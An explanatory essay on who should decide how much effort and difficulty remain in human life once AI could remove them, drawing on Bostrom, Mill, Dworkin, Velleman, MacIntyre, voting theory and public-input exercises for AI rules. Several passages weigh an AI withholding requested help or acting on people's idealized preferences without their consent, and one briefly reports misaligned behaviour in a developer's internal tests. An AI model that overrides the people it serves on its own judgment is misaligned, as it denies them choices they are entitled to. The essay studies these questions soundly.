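# Who should decide how much difficulty remains in human life once AI could remove it

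## The question and the situation it assumes

Preserved difficulty is effort, risk of failure or need that remains in human life even though an artificial intelligence could remove it. For most of history, nobody had to think about how much difficulty there should be. People worked, practised and worried because things would otherwise have gone undone, and circumstances determined how difficult life was. If an AI were able and willing to do all of this for them, somebody would set the amount of difficulty, on purpose or by neglect. The question is who, or what, has the authority to set it.

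### A world in which nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people safely develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and use it well. He calls the result a "solved world". In this world, human labour is obsolete, human nature is malleable, and life is "post-instrumental", which means that no practical purpose requires anybody's effort.

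The question assumes a situation that goes well beyond unemployment. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom treats unemployment as "shallow redundancy" and spends most of the book on "deep redundancy", where even efforts at self-improvement lose their point. For example, tiny robots could condition a sleeper's muscles overnight, and brain editing could add knowledge and skills without study.

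In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. He is fairly optimistic about life without these necessities. People could give themselves "artificial purpose", as golfers do when they agree to move the ball only with a club, so that the limit on the means is part of the goal. But he also remarks that "somebody somewhere" will have to decide what kind of future people want, and he mentions an AI lab, a government and a deliberation of all humanity as possibilities. He leaves open which of them would have the right to decide.

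People already face a small version of this problem. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of using AI about 45 tasks that an AI agent might take over, from booking travel to emotional support. Respondents who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less of that activity automated. Many were happy for the AI to do much of a task so long as they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. The scenarios were imagined, and the respondents can still do the tasks themselves, but their answers suggest that people care about who is in charge as well as how much work is left.

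Nate Soares works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, Soares (2023) agrees with people who object that a life without problems would be terrible. He writes that an AI could destroy the value of the future by "aggressively solving everyone's problems and giving everyone everything they ask for". He guesses that a good future leaves people real decisions with real consequences, and chances to get things wrong. He would still end senseless death, and the horrific and irreversible punishment that a moment's bad judgement can now bring.

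Soares does not say who should decide which obstacles are worth leaving and which harms are worth ending, and he thinks the first advanced AIs should not attempt it. One reader of the post proposed that a superintelligence think like a game developer, predicting the difficulty each person wants and adjusting the world to match. Another wanted a "soft cap", an AI that improves lives considerably but stops short of the maximum, so that people still have something to improve with their own brains. Both readers suggested an amount of difficulty, or a way to find one, and assumed that the AI would be entitled to impose it.

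This report assumes that some difficulty is worth keeping. Anyone who thinks otherwise can have the AI remove all of it, and will have little use for the rest of the discussion.

### Three questions that people run together

Whether difficulty is good is a question in the theory of value. The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that difficulty is part of what makes something an achievement. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but reaching the summit by helicopter hardly is. Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in some product. On this account, difficulty matters because difficult activity exercises the will, one of the capacities whose use makes a human life go well. Other philosophers contest this. Hirji, in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, proposes that an achievement may express any of a range of human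 capacities, so the will is not special.

Someone can agree with Bradford and still not know how much difficulty is right. She sees no good reason to wash clothes on a washboard, since people could spend the time on more valuable achievements. The right amount also varies from person to person. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most other adults.

Knowing how much difficulty is right for each person would not by itself entitle someone to impose it. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more medicine than their patients do, yet a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Authority doesn't require being correct in every case, either. A properly conducted jury trial binds the jailer even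 when the jury has made a mistake, and Estlund thinks it does so partly because such trials tend to get things right. A decider (the person, group, system or rule that sets the amount of preserved difficulty) might therefore be entitled to set it and still set it badly.

Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands, and an AI that declines to help commands nobody. A neighbour needs no authority to refuse to help move a piano, but the piano's owner can ask someone else. If one AI, or many AIs built to follow the same policy, were the only source of help, a refusal would determine what people have to do about as firmly as a law does, and it would seem to need the same sort of justification.

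### A cello, and an AI in the room

A man of fifty is learning the cello. An AI could play the music itself, better than he ever will. It could also teach him, which would spare him wasted effort but leave him the effort that learning requires. In Bostrom's solved world, it could even implant the skill, and he would wake up able to play.

Now suppose that the AI does none of these things, and he practises his scales in the evening. The people who built the AI to keep quiet have decided for him how many hundreds of hours he will spend practising, and he may never learn that there was an alternative. An AI that offered the implant after every wrong note would also influence him, by wearing down a resolve that he might otherwise have kept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* reports a more general argument by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who wrote about steering people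 towards better choices. They argue that any way of arranging the options makes some choices more likely than others, so some decision about the arrangement is inevitable. The arrangement includes the default, which is what happens to a person who makes no choice.

### Four candidates

Each person might decide alone. The cellist then picks the implant, the lessons or the silent room, and nobody else has a veto.

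A community such as a family, a profession, a town or a state might decide together how much difficulty to keep. An orchestra, for example, could agree that its members learn by practising, and the agreement would bind even a member who would rather not.

The AI might decide by working out people's idealized preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew more, had more time to think and had the character they wish they had. It would withhold the implant if the cellist, on reflection, would want it withheld. The best-known proposal of this kind, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, applies the idea to humanity as a whole.

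Fixed rules might instead determine how much difficulty remains. An AI would set up stable, understandable rules once and not adjust them for individuals. If no AI ever implanted skills, the cellist could plan his life around that fact, and asking for an exception would be useless.

In *Positive Alignment*, a call for AI that actively supports human flourishing, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that individuals and communities must keep the capacity to choose the goals a system pursues. They contrast "consented guidance", where users authorize a system to bring their actions into line with their own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals. An AI that acts on idealized preferences could be doing either, depending on whether the cellist asked it to.

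### Paternalism and consent

Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a paternalistic act or omission meets three conditions: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. An orchestra that bans implants to keep its own tradition alive is therefore not being paternalistic, though the ban might be wrong for other reasons.

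The condition about interference is hard to apply here. The encyclopedia describes a father who doubts one child's sense with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear whether the father has interfered with anything. An AI's help may be like that inheritance, or more like a public road, which everyone may use. Calling an AI paternalistic for withholding help assumes that the help is more like the road.

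Soft paternalism protects people only from choices made in ignorance or with impaired judgment. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because they share no language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. A soft paternalist AI would tell the cellist whatever it knew about people who had taken the implant, make sure he was not choosing in a fit of despair, and then do as he asked, whereas a hard paternalist AI might still refuse.

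In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe also distinguishes kinds of paternalism by the standard used to judge a person mistaken. The standard may be internal to that person's own point of view, which includes a "true" or "ideal" self, or it may come wholly from outside. An AI that consults idealized preferences uses an internal standard, which perhaps makes its interference easier to accept but does not mean the person has consented. Consent is agreement that a person actually and knowingly gives. Estlund insists that nobody can consent without realizing it, and that agreement under threat counts for nothing. Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person would have given under stated conditions but did not give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who know that they discount future benefits and might therefore agree to a law that forces them to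 wear seat belts. Much of the dispute about letting an AI decide is over how much hypothetical consent can justify.

### Difficulty and suffering

Difficulty is different from suffering. Difficulty is what a task demands of the person doing it, and suffering here means an unpleasant experience that the person wants to stop. A hard game of chess can absorb a player for hours without any suffering, and toothache is suffering that takes no skill or effort. The assumption that some difficulty is worth keeping is therefore no reason to keep toothache, or childhood leukaemia, which Bostrom uses as his example of something the world would simply be better without.

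Difficulty and suffering are hard to separate, because a real risk of failure carries a risk of being hurt. Astral Codex Ten's review of *Deep Utopia* discusses Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without helpful machines, where a climber who falls on Everest really dies. The reviewer asks what should happen when someone in a crevasse shouts that entering the zone was a mistake and begs for rescue, and whether the law should allow zones where no rescue comes. Anyone who decides to keep the mountain dangerous accepts some suffering in advance and will have to specify who may be exposed to it.

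### Five tests for a decider

Every candidate has to show that it can be trusted with the decision. Whether it can be depends on its knowledge, its motive, its accountability, the room it leaves to correct mistakes, and its fairness to people who had no say.

Knowledge is harder to get than a record of what people ask for. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people may later regret what satisfied them at the time, and may come to affirm what felt burdensome. It proposes a measure of this, "reflective endorsement". Let τ be the course of events and θ<sub>T</sub> the person's preferences at the end of it. The measure D(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) is how dissatisfied the person would be with τ, looking back from θ<sub>T</sub>, and a tolerance ε sets how much dissatisfaction is acceptable. The idea is sensible, but nobody knows θ<sub>T</sub> when the cellist makes his choice. Worse, in a world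 where human nature is malleable, the implant might also make him like implants, and he would then look back contentedly on almost anything.

A decider may also know what is good for people but want something else. Wheeler and colleagues note that a competent agent may serve its provider's commercial goals, or interest in keeping users engaged, at the user's expense. A company that sells lessons by the month has a reason to keep the cellist struggling, while one that sells implants has a reason to tell him that struggle is pointless. A government that finds idle citizens troublesome could also claim, for its own benefit, that hard work is good for them.

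Bad motives do less damage when somebody can demand reasons and enforce that demand. Voters can remove a council, but it is much less clear whom a cellist could complain to about an AI's estimate of his better self, or about a rule whose makers are gone. This is why Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single institution becomes a moral chokepoint.

Whoever decides will probably make mistakes, so it matters whether people can notice and undo them. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) describes how mistakes could go unnoticed. As people lean on AI, doing without it becomes harder and more uncomfortable, until in advanced cases they experience their dependence as a preference, which the paper calls "preference inversion". This is a theoretical prediction, not a finding, but if it is right, a lack of complaints would be poor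 evidence that the level of difficulty was good. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that people often encounter AI systems without having stable preferences, full information or reversible options, and calls for systems that "keep repair possible". For example, a cellist can give up lessons whenever he likes, but he might not be able to give back an implanted skill, or want to.

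Fairness to those who had no say concerns children, and above all people not yet born. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares, 2022) asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to fix their morals in place for the next two thousand years. Soares wants whoever holds power over the arrival of advanced AI to pass the large questions on to some healthy process that allows for moral growth, rather than lock in anyone's present opinions. A commenter replied that "there is no neutral procedure", because there are many ways of letting values evolve, most of them are bad, and picking one already expresses the values of the people who pick. This did not trouble the commenter, but it might trouble people born later, who would live with the chosen procedure and whatever difficulty it left them.

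## The case for letting each person choose

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of letting each person decide for themselves. When an adult of ordinary understanding does something that affects nobody else, or affects others only if they choose to be affected, Mill wants "perfect freedom, legal and social, to do the action and stand the consequences". Practising the cello, or giving it up, seems to be that kind of action.

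### Mill's case, with an AI in place of the public

One of Mill's arguments is that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the particular person. They also care less about the result. A majority will often be right about how people should treat one another, because its members are judging their own interests. But its opinion about how a person should run his own life is at best some people's view of what is good for others, and often mere distaste. So when the public interferes in private conduct, Mill expects it to do so "wrongly, and in the wrong place".

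This description fits a town council that fixed the cellist's hours of practice, but it might not fit an AI that had listened to him for years. The AI could predict better than he can how he will feel about the implant in ten years, and it need not share his neighbours' distastes. Sunstein reports a modern argument similar to Mill's, that public officials make errors too, so evidence of human bias may count against paternalism. This argument, too, is about human officials, and it weakens as the AI gets better.

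In *Paternalism* (1971), Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill against interfering with people's choices for their own good. The first weighs results, and it can establish only a presumption against interference, because interference will sometimes do more good than harm. The second values choosing in itself. Mill writes that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is best in itself. Superior knowledge does not answer this second argument, since an AI could be right about every hour of a cellist's practice and still deprive him of his standing as someone who runs his own life.

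The third chapter of *On Liberty* adds that judgement and self-control, like muscles, grow only with use, and that someone who lets others pick his plan of life needs no talent except imitation. This matters more if AI has taken over most other work. Deciding how hard to make one's life is itself difficult, since it requires thought and can go badly. An AI that made this decision for everyone would remove what may be one of the more valuable difficulties left.

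Mill also wants people to try different ways of living so that others can learn from the results. Skill implants are untested, unlike gambling, drunkenness and idleness, which his imagined opponents say the world has long since tried and condemned. If some people take an implant, some refuse, and some take it for languages but not for music, others can compare the results. Mill thinks even bad examples do good on the whole, because people who see the folly also see its painful consequences. But this depends on the consequences being visible, and if people come to experience their dependence on AI as a preference, they will look contented to their neighbours.

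People also differ in how much difficulty suits them. Some are miserable without a deadline, and others can enjoy a garden for forty years without wanting to win a prize for it. Mill remarks that a man needs either a tailor or a whole warehouse to find a coat that fits, and asks whether it is any easier to fit him with a life. These differences count against setting one level of difficulty for everyone, but they do not by themselves show that each person should choose their own, because an AI that measured each person and adjusted the difficulty to match would be a very good tailor.

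Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed that an AI act on humanity's idealized preferences, sympathizes a good deal with Mill. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he calls himself "strongly individualistic" and says that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He adds that people are happier when they steer their own lives. But he thinks he has no right to program this outlook into an AI, because he believes its makers should not impose their personal values on it.

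### How an offer can harm the person who receives it

Letting people choose seems to mean showing them what they could have. Dworkin argues in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988) that an extra option can harm even someone who is free to ignore it. A night cashier, for example, may prefer to be unable to open the safe, because robbers know he would open it at gunpoint. The economist Thomas Schelling had noticed a similar effect in bargaining, where a union leader whose members will not approve a pay cut can get better terms than one who is free to accept it.

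Dworkin also argues against the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people lose nothing by being given more liberty than they want, because they don't have to use it. Green (2012), in *Dworkin on choice*, summarizes Dworkin's reply that everyone else receives the liberty too, so a person can object to it even if he never uses his own. The cellist might turn down the implant and still mind living among people who have it.

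None of this depends on the popular idea that too many options overwhelm people. Dworkin's cashier has only one extra option and is thinking clearly. The evidence for the idea is also weak. When Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled fifty studies of it in 2010, the average effect was close to zero.

The philosopher J. David Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die* (1992, later revised), takes the argument furthest. He argues that a right to euthanasia would harm some patients even if patients never made mistakes about whether to die. A patient is ordinarily alive by default, but once someone offers her death, she can go on living only by declining it, and other people may expect her to explain why she does. Velleman thinks some patients should have help in dying, but he objects to making it a standing option. A dinner invitation has the same effect on a smaller scale, because the guest can no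 longer be absent without refusing. An offer of remedial lessons can do a different kind of damage by implying that the student is behind, which may shake his confidence until he needs them.

Velleman assumes that people choose well, so he denies that his argument is objectionably paternalistic. He wants to stop the person making the offer from doing harm, not to save anyone from a foolish decision.

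Before AI could help, a cellist practised because there was no other way to learn, and he didn't have to justify it to anyone, including himself. Once an AI offers him an implant that would let him play Bach tomorrow, he can still practise, but only by choosing to turn the implant down. His wife, who hears the same eight bars forty times a night, may reasonably ask why he does, and so may the quartet that is waiting for him to be good enough. Wanting to play Bach is no longer a sufficient answer, because the implant would let him do that. He needs another reason, such as love of the work itself, and he may not have one that lasts through a bad evening. He might eventually take the implant mainly to stop the argument.

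Suppose practising with no offer is worth 10 to the cellist, the implant 7, and practising after refusing it 5. He is right to accept, because 7 is more than 5, but the offer still leaves him 3 worse off. An observer who saw only that he accepted could not detect the loss, because a cellist for whom the implant had always been the best outcome would have accepted too.

The figures are invented, and for some people they would be reversed. A man who practises by choice may be prouder of it than one who had no alternative. In Velleman's case, the right to die, much of the pressure comes from a culture with little respect for dependence and from relatives who bear the cost of care. He compares it with a right to duel, which gives people new reasons to fight if everyone around them is obsessed with honour. In a society that admired unaided playing, the pressure would fall on those who took the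 implant. Having to justify practising scales is also much less serious than having to justify being alive. But the AI would also offer to take over the cooking, the gardening and the letter to an old friend, and the cellist could end up having to justify almost every effort he made.

*Dworkin on Choice*, a set of course notes, describes how prenatal tests and legal abortion have made it more of a choice to have a child with Down's syndrome. In *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, Annegarn extends Dworkin's argument to parents who would rather not enhance their children genetically. Once institutions make enhancement available, these parents cannot simply decline it, because refusing has bad consequences of its own. Annegarn concludes that the new option may reduce their autonomy.

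Mill's principle gives little protection against this kind of pressure. He allows people to avoid a man whose conduct they think foolish, to tell him so and to warn others about him, as long as they do not set out to punish him. If the quartet drops the cellist for being slow, no one has compelled him to do anything, and he has suffered what Mill would call a natural penalty.

Yudkowsky accepts that options can do harm, and he adds that they can do it by tempting people. He imagines a computer game with a side corridor, always visible, that lets the player avoid every enemy and still collect all the rewards for fighting them. The corridor makes the game worse even for a player who never takes it. One of his readers had felt this in games that let players change the difficulty at any time, where the urge to lower it came back after every hard battle.

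The stakes are higher in John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, where machines will alter a person's mind on request and nobody may stop an adult from ruining himself in one rash moment. Yudkowsky objects that people in such a world have to be strong at every moment. He would prefer the machines not to offer these powers, so that a person who wanted to edit his own brain would have to learn the neuroscience first, and by then might know better than to do it. He had once believed that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked, but he came to think he had believed this because it was easy to get others to accept.

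So a strongly individualistic writer ends up content to let an AI decide which options people are offered. One reader replied that the hard question is whom people trust to remove their choices, and whether that party may do so even if they do not trust it. Showing that offers can hurt people does not answer this, because it gives the AI a reason not to make them unprompted but no authority to refuse someone who asks. Velleman would let doctors refuse euthanasia even to patients who request it, but he also says that he would not entertain his argument if he thought people had a moral right to end their lives. Mill's followers think that people do have a right to decide how hard their own lives should be. If they are correct, respecting that right means accepting some harm from offers, which the AI should look for ways to reduce.

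### Refusing the offer in advance

One way to reduce it is to let the cellist decide about the offers too. He could tell the AI never to mention the implant, and to refuse if he asks for it after a bad evening. Dworkin's model for this is Odysseus, who has his men tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him. Odysseus has consented, so nobody needs to guess what he would have agreed to. People who know they have present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate benefits and burdens, have an obvious use for such an arrangement.

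Letting people tell an AI not to mention an option would help many of them, but individualists who rely on this concede a good deal. Velleman points out that asking someone whether he would like an invitation is usually as awkward as inviting him. Similarly, if an AI asks a cellist whether it should keep quiet about an implant that could replace practice, it has already told him the implant exists. He can no longer practise for the simple reason that there is no other way. At best, he has to justify his choice once instead of every night. The AI could spare him this entirely only by deciding not to mention the implant before he had heard of it, and then the choice would not have been his.

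The cellist may also change his mind. If at fifty he tells the AI to refuse him the implant, and it does so when he asks for one at fifty-three, his earlier wish overrules his later one. Dworkin thinks Odysseus's men may ignore him even if he claims to have changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against. But the cellist may have developed arthritis, which is a good reason to reconsider. Law and society seldom enforce requests of this kind. A 1984 Partisan Review essay on Schelling gives the example of a man who cannot send his overeating self to a "fat farm" against that self's will. An AI could enforce such a request for decades, so someone would have to decide when it expires.

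Asking the AI to hide the option achieves even less if everyone else knows about it, because the cellist will notice when his neighbours start playing beautifully after one night's sleep. He can practise as a matter of course only if most people around him do the same. The old situation is therefore a collective good, which no one person can secure by refusing the option.

### Choices that end choice

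Mill's principle does not cover children. He calls the existing generation master of "the entire circumstances" of the next, and he blames society if many people grow up unable to act on distant motives. Other people therefore decide how much difficulty a child meets, and this does much to shape the judgement the child will later use to choose as an adult.

Mill also limits what adults may choose. In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, he denies that a person can validly sell himself into slavery. He argues that the reason for leaving people's voluntary choices alone is their liberty, and a slave contract gives up all later liberty in a single act. Freedom, he says, cannot include the freedom not to be free. This argument applies even if the seller has found a kind master and is right that the bargain will make him happy.

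A man with a cello implant can still decide what to play, or sell the cello, so the implant does not enslave him. He would come much closer to slavery if he asked the AI to make all his decisions from then on and ignore any later request to stop, or if he asked it to remove his wish to make decisions. Some choices in favour of hardship raise the same problem. An irrevocable order to refuse a man all help would bind him for life, whereas Odysseus's men can untie him once the ship is past the Sirens.

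Dworkin builds on this exception. He thinks rational people would accept some restrictions as insurance against far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible decisions, especially where the restriction preserves their ability to make decisions later. For instance, he proposes a waiting period for suicide rather than an absolute ban. He would also put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and require them to use the least restrictive means. Under these rules, mountaineers could go on climbing, and the AI might make the cellist wait a month for an implant it could not later remove. Most individualists could probably accept that delay.

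It is harder to say who would apply the exception. A court can refuse to enforce a slave contract, and probably few people in Mill's England tried to make one. An AI that altered minds on request would face borderline cases every day, and the person making the request could not also judge whether it went too far.

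## The case for deciding as a community

A town council or a professional body could judge such requests because it isn't a party to them. But people who favour community decisions want communities to decide more than the hard cases. They think there are some difficulties that no one person should decide to keep or remove. Some would give these decisions to a whole electorate and others to the members of a craft, while others would accept any group that people are free to leave.

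### Conditions that people share

No one can decide privately whether an AI rescues every climber who calls from the mountain, or whether the local school still teaches long division, because the decision affects everyone in the town. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes the "circumstances of politics" as a need to act together despite disagreement about what to do. Voting lets people act together while they still disagree.

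Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) explains why the votes should be equal. People live in what Christiano calls a common world. Its arrangement affects nearly all of each person's basic interests, and each tends to favour the arrangement that suits their own life. When everyone has one vote, the losers can see for themselves that the others have treated them as equals. An AI might weigh everybody's interests more accurately than any election does, but the losers would have to trust that it had done so.

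Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, has said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and for people having agency. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. In Estlund's terms, Altman could be right about how much risk people should bear, but that would not make him the boss.

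This argument applies only to the common world, and it is hard to say where the common world ends. Mill's followers will say that a man's cello practice is outside it. A majority could reply that implants change what audiences expect and what a quartet asks of its members, but by that reasoning almost any private choice becomes a public matter. Christiano accepts a limit, since he thinks a majority loses its authority when it takes away basic liberties. That limit wouldn't settle the town's dispute, because people would disagree about whether taking an implant, or living where nobody has one, is a basic liberty.

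### Standards that practitioners maintain

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a different reason in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines an adult who pays a child in sweets to play chess, with extra sweets for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, it has every reason to cheat. In time it may start to care about the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess requires, and then cheating would defeat the child's own purpose. MacIntyre calls the sweets an external good, because the child could get them in other ways, and the skill an internal good, because it can be gained only by playing chess or games very like it.

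A practice, in MacIntyre's sense, is a complex cooperative activity with internal goods, which people achieve by trying to meet the activity's standards of excellence. Farming is a practice, for example, but planting turnips is not. Beginners have to accept that a practice's standards are more reliable than their own taste. A cellist can't make his intonation good by deciding he likes it. Generations of players have worked out what good playing is, and players can revise those standards together, but he can't revise them alone.

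If MacIntyre is right, authority over how difficult the cello should be belongs to cellists. Electorates and AI companies know too little about it. But cellists' authority covers only people who want to belong to their community. An orchestra may refuse a seat to a man with an implant, but it has no right to stop him from playing at home. A community has even less authority over outsiders. In 2026, mathematicians' declarations about AI could not bind the companies that were solving mathematical problems.

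It is also unclear how much difficulty the internal goods require. A musician with an implant might meet every standard of intonation and phrasing. He has missed something if the good lies in learning to play well rather than in playing well, and practitioners may disagree about which it is. Chess players kept playing after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, so a practice can survive something that does it better. Free material goods might even help a practice, since nobody in Bostrom's solved world would need to cheat at chess for money, although some people would still cheat for fame.

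MacIntyre worries that institutions such as universities and orchestras can corrupt the practices they support, because they have to pursue money and status. A guild that insists on seven years of apprenticeship may be defending the craft or its members' incomes, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

### Many communities and a right to leave

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), lists very different people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks it could not, so instead of a utopia he proposes a framework in which anyone may found a community and try to attract members, anyone may leave, and nobody may impose a vision of the good life on people who have not joined. A community can be far stricter than Nozick would allow a state to be. One town could ban skill implants while another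 gave them to every resident.

Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He thinks a community has authority because its members acquiesce in it, so it need not be democratic or treat them as a liberal would, provided they are free to leave. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander compares the old cultures, which told people what work to do and whom to marry, with a liberalism much like Mill's. He imagines enough islands for every group to have one and live there by its own rules. A central government stops the islands from harming one another and makes sure people can leave.

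This defence of community decisions is close to the case for individual choice, because each person still decides. They choose a community and its level of difficulty instead of deciding about each offer of help. If the cellist moved to a town where nobody has an implant, he could again practise as a matter of course, which refusing an implant at home would not allow.

### What a vote would choose

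Suppose five people live together and the AI can provide only one level of difficulty for all of them, from 0, where it does everything, to 100, where it does nothing. Their favourite levels are 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if each person likes other levels less the further they are from their favourite in either direction, the median favourite beats every other level in a head-to-head majority vote. Here the median is 30. The people who want 30, 70 and 90 would all vote for 30 over any lower level, and the people who want 10, 20 and 30 would all vote for it over any higher one.

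The distances between 30 and the levels the five people want are 20, 10, 0, 40 and 60, which add up to 130. No other single level gives a smaller total. The average of the five wishes, 44, gives 144. So if a unit of distance matters equally to everyone, no single level is better than the one chosen by vote, but two of the five people still get much less difficulty than they want.

If the group splits, the total distance falls sharply. The three who want little difficulty would vote for 20, and their distances add up to 20. The other two could settle anywhere between 70 and 90, and their distances would also add up to 20, for a total of 40. Five communities of one person each would bring the total to zero. By this measure, individual choice is therefore better than any community, unless people get something from sharing a level of difficulty that they can't get alone, as the members of a string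 quartet do. The figures don't include that benefit.

Black's result fails when somebody's preferences have two peaks. Suppose a trio votes on whether its members must practise a little, a moderate amount or a lot. Anna prefers a little, then a moderate amount, then a lot. Ben prefers a moderate amount, then a lot, then a little. Clara prefers a lot, but thinks that if the trio isn't going to be serious it may as well take things easy, so she ranks a moderate amount last. When the options are voted on in pairs, a little beats a moderate amount, a moderate amount beats a lot, and a lot beats a little. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the outcome. Clara's view about difficulty is understandable, since half-hearted effort can seem worse than none.

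The result also depends on difficulty being a single quantity. If people vote on hours of practice and physical danger together, there is usually no package that beats all the others. The result depends, too, on voters being able to propose any level. If the AI's makers offered the five people only 0 or 70, the person who wants 30 would choose 0 because it is closer. 0 would then win by three votes to two, and the AI would do everything.

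### Asking the public how an AI should behave

Several AI developers have asked members of the public how their systems should behave. They didn't ask how much effort an AI should leave to people, but these exercises give some idea of whether a large group can decide an AI's behavior at all.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to have the public write rules for a chatbot, run in 2023 by the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates and nonsense, which left 275 statements, and turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution", a written list of principles from which a model learns how to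 respond.

They didn't simply count votes. A computer sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions, and each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the second:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Suppose 90 per cent of people belong to group A and the rest to group B. If 95 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B like a rule, it gets 87.5 per cent in a plain vote. Its "group-aware consensus" score multiplies the two groups' approval rates, giving 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The cut-off worked out at 0.723, so the rule fails, and the small group has something close to a veto.

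About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in the one Anthropic had written for its model, Claude. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other declined to answer. These were research models, but Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the exercise to Claude 3's constitution.

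For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its systems should behave. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes to the document, postponed others and rejected others. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

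Discussion played a larger part in a November 2025 forum where 503 people from the United States and India considered AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants received balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They were happy to hand over repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of handing over medical and financial ones, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, and became more open to the latter if users had to give final approval. That condition is the closest any of the exercises came to preserving difficulty, though participants mostly wanted to keep control rather than work. Meta, one of six companies involved, hopes the forum will be a blueprint for more discussion, but it doesn't name any AI model that changed as a result.

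Other developers have consulted larger and smaller groups. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open Swiss model, describes a charter for the model's behaviour and a survey of 163 Swiss residents about it. In March 2026 Anthropic published a study in which nearly 81,000 users described their hopes and fears about AI. Its *Societal Impacts* says the company uses such findings to change Claude's behaviour. Anthropic has also talked with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that one session led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments, and that misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests. The company hopes such conversations "might inform" its constitution for Claude, which it is still writing.

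*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scale from the planner Sherry Arnstein that distinguishes consulting citizens from giving them power. By that scale, nearly all of these exercises are consultation. The 2023 experiment came closest to handing over a decision, but the model its participants controlled was not going to be sold. The experiments show that ordinary people can write rules a model can learn from without any obvious loss of ability. No one has tested whether a company would obey a public that wanted its product to do less.

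The form of the question would matter a great deal. OpenAI concedes that its participants judged each difference in behaviour separately, without weighing one principle against another. If a town voted separately on whether AI should take over cooking, gardening and music teaching, residents might say yes each time and then dislike a life in which they no longer did any of the three. A vote about difficulty would need to present whole ways of life, and someone would have to decide which ones to list.

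### Who belongs to the community

In the example of the five people, if two newcomers join who both want 90, the median rises from 30 to 70. Whoever decides on membership can therefore decide the level, and the members can't settle membership by voting, because they would first need to know who may vote.

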